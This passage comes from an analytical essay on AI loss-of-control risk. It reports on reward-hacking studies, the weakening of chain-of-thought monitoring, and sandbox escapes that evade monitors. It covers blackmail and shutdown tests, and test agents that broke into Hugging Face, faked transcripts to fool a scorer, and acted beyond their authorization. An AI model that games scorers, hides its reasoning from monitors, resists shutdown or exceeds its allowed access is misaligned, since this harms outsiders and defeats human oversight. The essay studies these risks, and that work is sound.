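An agent that tampers with a scorer is usually trying to get the score its developer trained it to seek, so the cheating does not show that it has aims of its own. The more frightening accounts of lost control depend on an agent that works against people in many situations, including ones where no score is at stake. The main dispute is whether small cheats lead to that behavior. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the claim that they do.

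Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct, according to Faisal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports a more limited spillover in a preregistered set of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Some agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, then moved on to a new problem with no teammates' work to look at. Of these, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. This cheating on tasks does not resemble an agent trying to keep its operators from switching it off.

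Even a low cheating rate can produce many cheats when companies use agents on a large scale. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% rate held in ordinary use, an operator running a million tasks a day would face 8,000 cheats a day. Most would probably be trivial. The harm depends on what the agent has access to, and AISI points out that a more capable model could do more damage with each cheat even if it cheated no more often.

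### Whether people would notice

The easiest way to check whether an agent cheated is to ask it, but when AISI did this, models did not consistently admit to what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, which would not make their answers any more reliable.

A better source is the chain of thought, the text that many models write while working through a problem. A developer can have a second AI model, called a monitor, read this text and raise an alarm. But in AISI's tests the models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much it writes before each step, and it rarely wrote anything before the step that counted as cheating. In other cases a model's reasoning considered whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway.

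*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring a model's reasoning text as a chain of five conditions, all of which must hold. The last is that the monitor catches the harm, which can fail if the monitor is too weak or colludes with the model it is checking. Effective monitoring therefore requires both informative reasoning text and a good monitor.

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI had warned in May 2026 that such methods might erode. They based their assessment partly on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities. The institute then tracked the problem in its tests of unreleased models and published the results in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill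 and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

One such property is a model's need to write out its working, which leaves a record that silent reasoning would not. AISI gave models mathematics problems to see how hard a problem they could solve without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier result, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave subjects out in ordinary use without being told to.

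One possible cause is that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has improved. If so, a small adjustment at the end of training is unlikely to fix the problem. Developers are also unlikely to give up better pretraining, because it is one of the main ways they make models more capable.

Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as a record by penalizing what the model writes there. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it when a monitor found plans to cheat in its reasoning. The model largely stopped writing openly about cheating, so anyone who read only its reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. But the model went on cheating, and the penalty had partly taught it to hide its intent.

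Avoiding such penalties doesn't remove the pressure entirely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) pointed out that the same weights partly produce both a model's reasoning and its final answers. Training the answers to look good can therefore make the reasoning look good too, even if no one scores it. The paper also warned that developers who use the reasoning to find and fix loopholes over successive training runs may gradually select for models whose reasoning reveals less.

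A monitor can also check an agent's actions without reading its reasoning. AISI told models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor reviewed only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 got out unnoticed in a little under half of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models did so in fewer than one in six. But AISI tested the model with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it got out unnoticed in about one in six of all its runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

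Monitoring is weaker than it was but still useful. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in the capability results it has published. Its staff read the records by hand and also use an AI monitor. A company with millions of sessions a day can't read its records by hand. AISI's claim also has an unavoidable weakness, because any cheating that nobody detected would be missing from the count. AISI therefore treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

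Even AISI, an institute whose purpose is to test dangerous models, had evidently not been watching them closely enough before its own incident. The changes it made afterward included monitoring evaluations while they run and tightening limits on internet access. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) concludes more broadly from that summer's incidents that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the systems can do.

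Detection can also come too late to help, because other agents may copy a cheat that they can still read. In one of Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat that was still visible to them in the shared record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

### The objection that the tests are contrived

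*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Scheming here means the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. The ape researchers were able people, but they badly wanted to find language and read human meaning into striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that many of Nim's signs followed prompts from the trainers. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in work on scheming: too much reliance on anecdote, too few control conditions, weak theory, and a readiness to describe a model's output in terms of human wants and beliefs.

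The objection fits the blackmail experiment well. The inbox contains an affair, a deadline and little else of interest, and a system trained on an enormous amount of fiction may simply continue the story as fiction usually would. The researchers also removed the harmless alternatives, then described the outcome in terms of motive. In its summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Anthropic refers to "willingness" to do harm and says that the behavior came from "deliberate strategic reasoning". The evidence for that reasoning is text that the model wrote, and the monitoring research gives good reason to doubt that such text accurately reflects why a model acts. People who cite those doubts to support premise 2 can't fairly treat the same kind of text as reliable evidence of motive when arguing for premise 1.

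The shutdown tests are open to a similar complaint. Palisade gave the models two conflicting orders, and critics can say that it then labeled one way of resolving the conflict "resistance". DeepMind's follow-up supports the critics. Selection is also a problem, because researchers can try many scenarios and the press rarely covers a model that does its job.

One reply is that contrived tests have a legitimate use. Engineers crash cars into walls at speeds and angles they choose, and nobody takes the results as an estimate of how often people hit walls. Similarly, the blackmail experiment shows that a model's training did not rule out blackmail. Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. If it had been playing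 along with an obvious fiction, it should have blackmailed more often when it wrote that it was being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues could fairly answer that what a model writes about its beliefs is also only text.

Later work avoids more of the faults. Vaid registered the experiments in advance and in some of them changed only the label on a cheat, a control that critics had asked for. Kouremetis compared the same tasks under different instructions. AISI did not prompt its models to cheat, and Zhang studied sessions of real work. None of these studies depends on attributing a motive to the model. Harm doesn't depend on motive either. In Gray Swan's scenario, the team lost its 9,100-megabyte file whether or not the agent meant harm.

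The right remedy still depends on why an agent breaks rules. If its orders were unclear, clearer orders should fix the problem, and they largely did in most of the models that Palisade and Kouremetis tested. If training has given it a lasting aim, it may follow clear orders only when it expects someone to check. The criticism is strongest on this point, because experiments so far can't reliably distinguish the two causes.

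### How far the evidence supports each premise

Premise 1 is true of current systems if it means that AI agents sometimes act against clear instructions. Independent groups have found this with different methods, in tests and in real use, at rates ranging from under 1% of runs to more than half. Good training greatly reduces these rates. There is much weaker support for the stronger version, in which a system persistently resists correction to serve its own aims. The evidence for it comes largely from invented scenarios, and in the best-known shutdown tests, the resistance mostly disappeared when researchers gave clearer instructions.

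The evidence on premise 2 is more mixed, but misconduct is getting harder to detect. Monitors catch a good deal of it, especially when people also review the records. But models are unreliable when asked about their own conduct, and they are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, a trend that AISI saw no sign would reverse by itself. These findings support the claim that people may fail to notice misconduct. The premise also covers failing to stop a system in time. Laboratory tests are poor evidence on that because the researchers normally keep control of the computers running the model.

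## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of some of the computers it was using to test how well its models could hack. The models, running as agents, broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for download. Both companies and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have published accounts of what happened.

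### The test and the message board

OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses such results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the most the models could do. The agents were still told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail, according to METR.

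About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never planned to release it.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of them, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among these 198. The agents were not supposed to communicate, and OpenAI had put each one in a separate sandbox without internet access, but all of them could use a shared service for installing software. On July 8, an agent stuck on its task used this service to leave a note asking for help. Other agents found the note and replied, and about 1,200 of them went on to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

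Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and wrote that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked onto the public internet. By the next afternoon, roughly 700 agents had joined an attack on the company. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. OpenAI's technical report says they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no tampering with the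 company's public models and datasets. Most of the agents' about 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026).

### What the agents were after

OpenAI at first said the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. It had an AI system classify the reasons 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and a model's written reasons are weak evidence of why it acts. But the agents' conduct also supports METR's conclusion, because an agent that already has the right flag has little use for a stolen solution.

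Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged the same limit but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few agents refused to join. The group dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after one agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Many of the same agents were still prepared to break into the company's servers. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

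Some agents tampered with records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked commands or results, and all of these fakes were small trials. The agents said they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and METR found only rare, weak signs that they were trying to hide from people.

That last finding is less certain than the others. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it marked any removals that mattered to its conclusions.

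### How people noticed and stopped it

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks before the break-in. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's two August reports.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
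| June 27 | A security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 4–7 | Heavy agent traffic crashed the software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and restarted the tests |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected an intrusion | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
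| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced an attack by AI agents of unknown origin | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced some of them |

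Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned only from that last exchange that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI announced this on July 21, and lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days later.

After Hugging Face shut them out, agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems. On July 19, the day of the alert, they gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers. In a separate test that day, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the software service. They then changed network settings in a way that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. OpenAI says these events did not affect customer data or products and played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. METR's investigation covered only events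 up to July 13, so OpenAI is the only source for what happened on July 19.

Stopping the models took more than a week. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20, and by July 23 it believed it had shut down all work using the research model's family. Staff then found another version in use and shut it down on July 29.

OpenAI's response also came too late to end the attack on Hugging Face. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on July 12. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but does not know what it was. Hugging Face dealt with those that remained.

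### Loss of control or a badly run test

The break-in can be read as the loss-of-control argument coming true. Agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them, left the environment built to hold them, and harmed a company that had no part in running the test. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the break-in "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and OpenAI uses the same phrase. This reading explains why agents carried on after writing that the attack was out of bounds, and why they collected much more access than any one task needed. Of the 100 agents in METR's sample, 66 mentioned a general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Writers who worry about loss of control have long predicted that agents with very different goals would seek such resources.

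But these agents were trying to get a good score, and the facts fit poorly with the more frightening scenario in which an AI system fights to keep running. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results might help the others. When Hugging Face revoked their access, several simply wrote that they would wait, or told the others that the credentials no longer worked.

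The alternative is to blame OpenAI, which told its models to hack, removed the usual filters, set tasks that may have been impossible, and restarted the test after repeated warnings. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. OpenAI's technical report likewise calls the incident an "outlier scenario".

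OpenAI's later experiments give this reading some support. When the company added the instructions and software that accompany its public products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not applied them to this test. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is less impressive because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to help improve its monitoring.

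The hacking test does not explain how the trouble began, because the first two agents involved had not been told to hack anything. On May 8, an agent working on a spreadsheet could not reach files it needed, so it tried to break into the software service. Four days later, another agent left the first note there because its task was missing a protein database. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and that training had rewarded it.

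Bad containment is also a way of losing control. Premise 2 is that people may fail to notice or stop a system in time, which can happen when an organization turns off its monitors and misjudges its alerts. In this case engineers noticed something odd, but nobody with authority understood it and stopped the test in time. Better management could fix much of that, which is a reason for optimism about OpenAI's next test, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was in control of this one.

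The incident is therefore strong evidence for at least the modest form of premise 1, and for the part of premise 2 about noticing in time. It is weaker evidence that people cannot stop such systems, since they did regain control, with some luck and the victim's help. It adds little to premise 3, because the reported harm was to data, credentials and computer systems, and nobody was physically hurt. The incident was not a loss of control under the international expert definition, which requires recovery to be impossible or extremely costly, though legal definitions vary.

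### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the community. Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, putting the public and critical infrastructure at risk. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes a similar charge about inadequate monitoring. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

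The state also accuses OpenAI of unfair and unlawful business practices, including deceiving the public about this attack and similar incidents. It wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the alleged practices. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that, according to the complaint, OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators full details. That number is hard to interpret unless we know what counted as a loss of control.

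These claims rest on older and broader law than SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because California's law on unlawful business practices allows a plaintiff to rely on breaches of other statutes. But SB 53 may not have required a report of this incident. Its duty to report a loss of control applies only when someone dies or suffers bodily injury, though the statute also lists other kinds of reportable incident. OpenAI did not mention a report under SB 53 in its August summary of its response, but the company may still have made one.

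OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's detailed published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with the attorney general's office. Other labs appear to share the problem. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had disclosed agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

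The fact that other companies have the same problem does not show that OpenAI took reasonable care. Some of the state's best evidence comes from OpenAI's own technical report, including its account of the June 27 alert. The nuisance claim may be harder to prove, because the main victim was a single company and much of the harm to the wider public that Bonta describes has not yet happened.

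## Whether losing control could cause mass harm

The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. Premise 3 is that losing control could still lead to a public disaster. Its defenders may mean that an AI system could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, which is roughly SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. Or they may be making the much stronger claim that AI systems could kill everyone or permanently take power away from humanity.

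The two claims concern very different amounts of harm. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, so a disaster less than a hundredth as costly could still pass the legal threshold. People debating legislation often treat the two claims as one. Supporters cite the danger of extinction to defend a bill about billion-dollar accidents, and opponents dismiss extinction as science fiction and conclude that the bill is unjustified.

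### Routes from lost control to public harm

An AI system that nobody can stop is harmless if it can't reach anything that matters. Stix and colleagues therefore look at three features of a system's surroundings: its deployment context (what it is for and where it runs), its affordances (what it could reach and use) and its permissions (what its operators allow it to do). An organization can change all three without understanding how the model works internally.

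Attacking infrastructure takes a lot of skill. To damage a power grid, for example, an agent would have to break into the computers that run it, stay unnoticed long enough to act, and know which commands do physical damage. Agents have already broken into less protected targets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as bad. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs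 of the AISI evaluation that harmed outsiders.

None of this shows that an agent could black out a region. Grid operators often keep their control equipment off the internet, and crews can operate some of it by hand. But even a temporary, regional blackout could pass the legal threshold. After a winter storm cut off power to millions of Texans in February 2021, the state health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from cold.

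Services that depend on AI could also fail without any attack. This doesn't require a very capable system, but it does require that many organizations rely on the same one, that it acts instead of just advising, and that nobody has practiced working without it. Ordinary software has shown how this can happen. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but customers needed days to repair their machines. Parametrix, an insurance analytics company, estimated that the largest American companies lost $5.4 billion, though much of that was lost business, which a statute about property damage might not count. An AI system with the same reach could fail in a similar way, and Stix and colleagues point out that such malfunctions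 might happen even if developers solved misalignment.

The clearest evidence on weapons is about people misusing AI. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This suggests lack of knowledge is becoming a weaker barrier, but a system acting on its own would also need a reason to want a weapon, as well as laboratories, materials and people to do the physical work. Carlsmith lists ways it might recruit people, including payment, persuasion and blackmail, but stresses that developing technology takes time and equipment that others may notice.

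The safeguards against this route can also fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, an automated filter. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company therefore lowered its assessment of its chemical and biological safeguards for that period.

Automated AI research could cause harm indirectly by making the other routes more likely, because it could produce more capable systems sooner and leave people less time to test them. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company worded this less confidently in the private version of the document, and that METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the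 company's leading indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

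### Carlsmith's argument for the larger claim

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans. They also understand, reasonably accurately, what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve.

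The central idea is that power is useful for almost any goal. An agent trying to finish a research project or earn money would do better with more computers, more funds and nobody able to switch it off, so it could come into conflict with people without hating them. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A capable agent with the wrong objective would work against efforts to contain it.

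The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. The probability given for each premise is conditional on all the earlier ones being true, so multiplying the six gives the probability that all of them are true. The last column shows the running product.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 | Chain so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
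| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
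| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, destroying most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new numbers for the premises.

Since the result is a product, it changes in proportion to each number in it. Someone certain of premise 1, perhaps because of the progress since 2021, would get 7.9%. Doubling premise 3 to 80% gives 10.3%, while cutting it to 10% gives 1.3%. Raising premise 1 to 80%, premise 3 to 55% and premise 4 to 75% also gives 10%, though each change would seem modest on its own. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

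Premise 3 is one of the two he was least sure of. He expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment, unless systems were actively hiding them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates his argument, lists as a precondition that some systems will be able to distinguish training from real use. That is now partly true, since Bengio and colleagues found that models had come to distinguish tests from deployment more often. This is a reason to assign premise 3 a higher probability, although the large drop in cheating between some successive models is a reason to lower it, if the improvement is real.

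Premise 5 covers the longest step, from a trillion dollars of damage to the end of human power. A trillion dollars is about the damage done by six Hurricane Katrinas, which would be terrible but would leave humans far from losing power. Carlsmith expected people to respond to earlier disasters by recalling products, passing laws and perhaps banning some systems, much as nuclear accidents helped to shrink the nuclear industry. He also explained why such warnings might not be enough. Developers might fix the symptom and leave the cause. For example, punishing a system for lying might teach it to tell only lies that nobody would detect. OpenAI's experiment with penalizing a model's written reasoning later produced something similar. More capable systems would also make fewer visible mistakes, and some developers would continue despite the warnings, putting pressure on more careful competitors.

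The format of the argument can distort the answer too. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each extra premise tends to push the total down. Even six premises at 90% each give only 53%. As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises and still got about 5%, though he admitted that he was used to his earlier numbers by then. The figure is also a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because the catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. He also pointed out that the people he talks to most about the subject already worry about it, which could bias his estimate upward. The 5% is best read as a summary of one careful person's opinions, useful mainly because critics can say which premise is wrong.

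### The smaller claim needs fewer premises

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gives his first four premises yields 13.5%, more than two and a half times his figure for existential catastrophe. The fourth premise requires a trillion dollars of damage, a thousand times the legal threshold. Anyone who accepts these four premises therefore accepts far more than a law like SB 53 assumes, even if they reject the last two.

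The smaller claim doesn't need all four of those either. An agent could cause a billion-dollar accident without outperforming the best humans at anything and without any interest in power. It would have to act outside its limits, have access to something that can hurt many people, and go unstopped for a few hours or days. The evidence for premise 1 of the public safety argument establishes the first condition, and the weeks of missed warnings at OpenAI make the third plausible. Whoever deploys the system decides what it can access, so the second condition can change quickly and without any scientific breakthrough.

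But all of these conditions would have to hold in the same place at the same time, and none of the incidents that AISI, Anthropic, METR and OpenAI have described came near either legal figure. The smaller claim is therefore also a forecast, although it requires much less extrapolation from what people have already observed.

### Slow adoption and ordinary safeguards

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this step will be easy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it. Adoption is slowest where mistakes would be most dangerous. A model may improve within months, but a hospital or a utility needs years to change its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators.

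Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. In their view, even a very capable system can't do much without access, and engineers have familiar ways to limit access, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each program only the permissions it needs. In response to the old story of an AI that pursues a badly worded goal until it destroys the world, they argue that a system that bad at understanding instructions would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a big one.

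If they are right, Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 are too high, and halving both would cut his total to 1.3%. Their argument also weakens the case that losing control could cause mass harm through services that depend on AI, at least for now. It is less convincing about attacks. OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face over the internet even though Hugging Face had not adopted them, so caution about adopting AI doesn't protect an organization from somebody else's agent. AI companies also use their newest models in their own research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt them.

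Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI's failure was ordinary and that better management could fix it. This is largely true, and it is one reason they favor making society more resilient over restricting the technology. The remaining disagreement is about a system that behaves well on small jobs because it predicts that somebody will check them. People would trust such a system more than they should, and a gradual rollout might not expose it.

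### How fast AI could improve itself

Many of the more alarming forecasts assume that AI systems will soon improve themselves faster than people can follow. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns that self-improving AI could make the rate of progress "uncontrollable", and that humanity may not survive the transition.

Whether AI self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends on how fast the amount of research AI systems can do grows compared with the amount each further improvement requires. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability doubles the amount of research that AI systems can do, and that each new doubling takes *k* times as much research as the one before. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the last. If *k* is 1.5, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the previous one, and an unlimited number of doublings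 would in theory take only four times as long as the first. If *k* is 2.5, each doubling takes a quarter longer, so progress slows down.

David Thorstad, the philosopher who criticized the shutdown tests, gives several reasons to expect a slowdown in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Good ideas get harder to find. By one estimate he uses, doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Work that AI can't speed up, such as building factories or running long experiments, would come to limit the pace of progress. Energy and materials are limited, and in some fields exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains in performance.

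The chip figure is weaker evidence for a slowdown than it looks. An 18-fold rise over about twenty doublings is roughly 15% more effort per doubling, so *k* would be about 1.15, far below the 2 needed for a slowdown. Bottlenecks are the better objection because they undermine the assumption that twice the capability means twice the research. Current models provide some support for this objection. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task, and judged it probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The speed-up that METR later calculated at Anthropic shows that AI already contributes a lot to AI research, but a single figure from one point in time isn't enough to determine whether *k* is above or below 2.

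Even if Thorstad is entirely right on this point, much of premise 3 is unaffected. Carlsmith says he puts less weight than some writers on very rapid improvement, although he agrees that it would leave less time to correct mistakes. The smaller claim doesn't depend on very rapid improvement at all.

### LeCun's case for building control in

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the idea that AI systems will come to want power as they become more intelligent. He thinks that people want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, and that a machine would have only the drives its designers gave it. In August 2025, in response to a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, he wrote that developers should "hardwire the architecture of AI systems" so that they could act only to serve objectives people had set, within guardrails. He suggested guardrails including submission to humans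 and empathy. LeCun also argues that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, Carlsmith's premise 1 is less likely to hold in the near term.

The remark about domination doesn't address Carlsmith's argument, in which agents seek power because it is useful, not because they enjoy it. LeCun's design is a more serious reply, since a system that could consider only permitted actions would have no way to seek power outside them. But no one hardwired such guardrails into the models behind the 2026 incidents. Someone would also have to write the guardrails in a form that a machine can apply. In Gray Swan's test, the agent that deleted another team's file was following its objective of freeing up storage. A guardrail such as "don't harm others" would have helped only if the agent had recognized the deletion as harm.

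His doubts about language models are a reason to worry less about extinction, but they hardly weaken the smaller claim, which requires only an unreliable agent with too much access.

### What experts estimate

Surveys show that opinions differ widely and depend heavily on the question. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. The second can't be more likely than the first, because it is a special case of it. Different groups answered the two questions, but the mismatch still suggests that many of the researchers did not have settled probabilities.

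In a 2022 forecasting tournament, described by Ezra Karger and colleagues in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), participants estimated the risks of an AI catastrophe and of human extinction separately. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave median estimates of about 2% and 0.4%. Both groups considered the catastrophe at least four times as likely as extinction, but their estimates remained far apart after months of discussion. The forecasts also predate the AI agents that now matter most.

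The 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues reports that experts' views on loss of control range from implausible to likely, and it does not try to settle the matter with a number. The contributors themselves disagree, since they include Kapoor, who belonged to the writing group, and Narayanan, who was a senior adviser. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems could not yet escape control in the demanding sense they use, but were getting better at relevant skills such as working autonomously. They described AI capabilities as "jagged", because systems fail at some simple tasks while succeeding at hard ones, and thought that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue or accelerate dramatically.

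### What keeps the risk low at present

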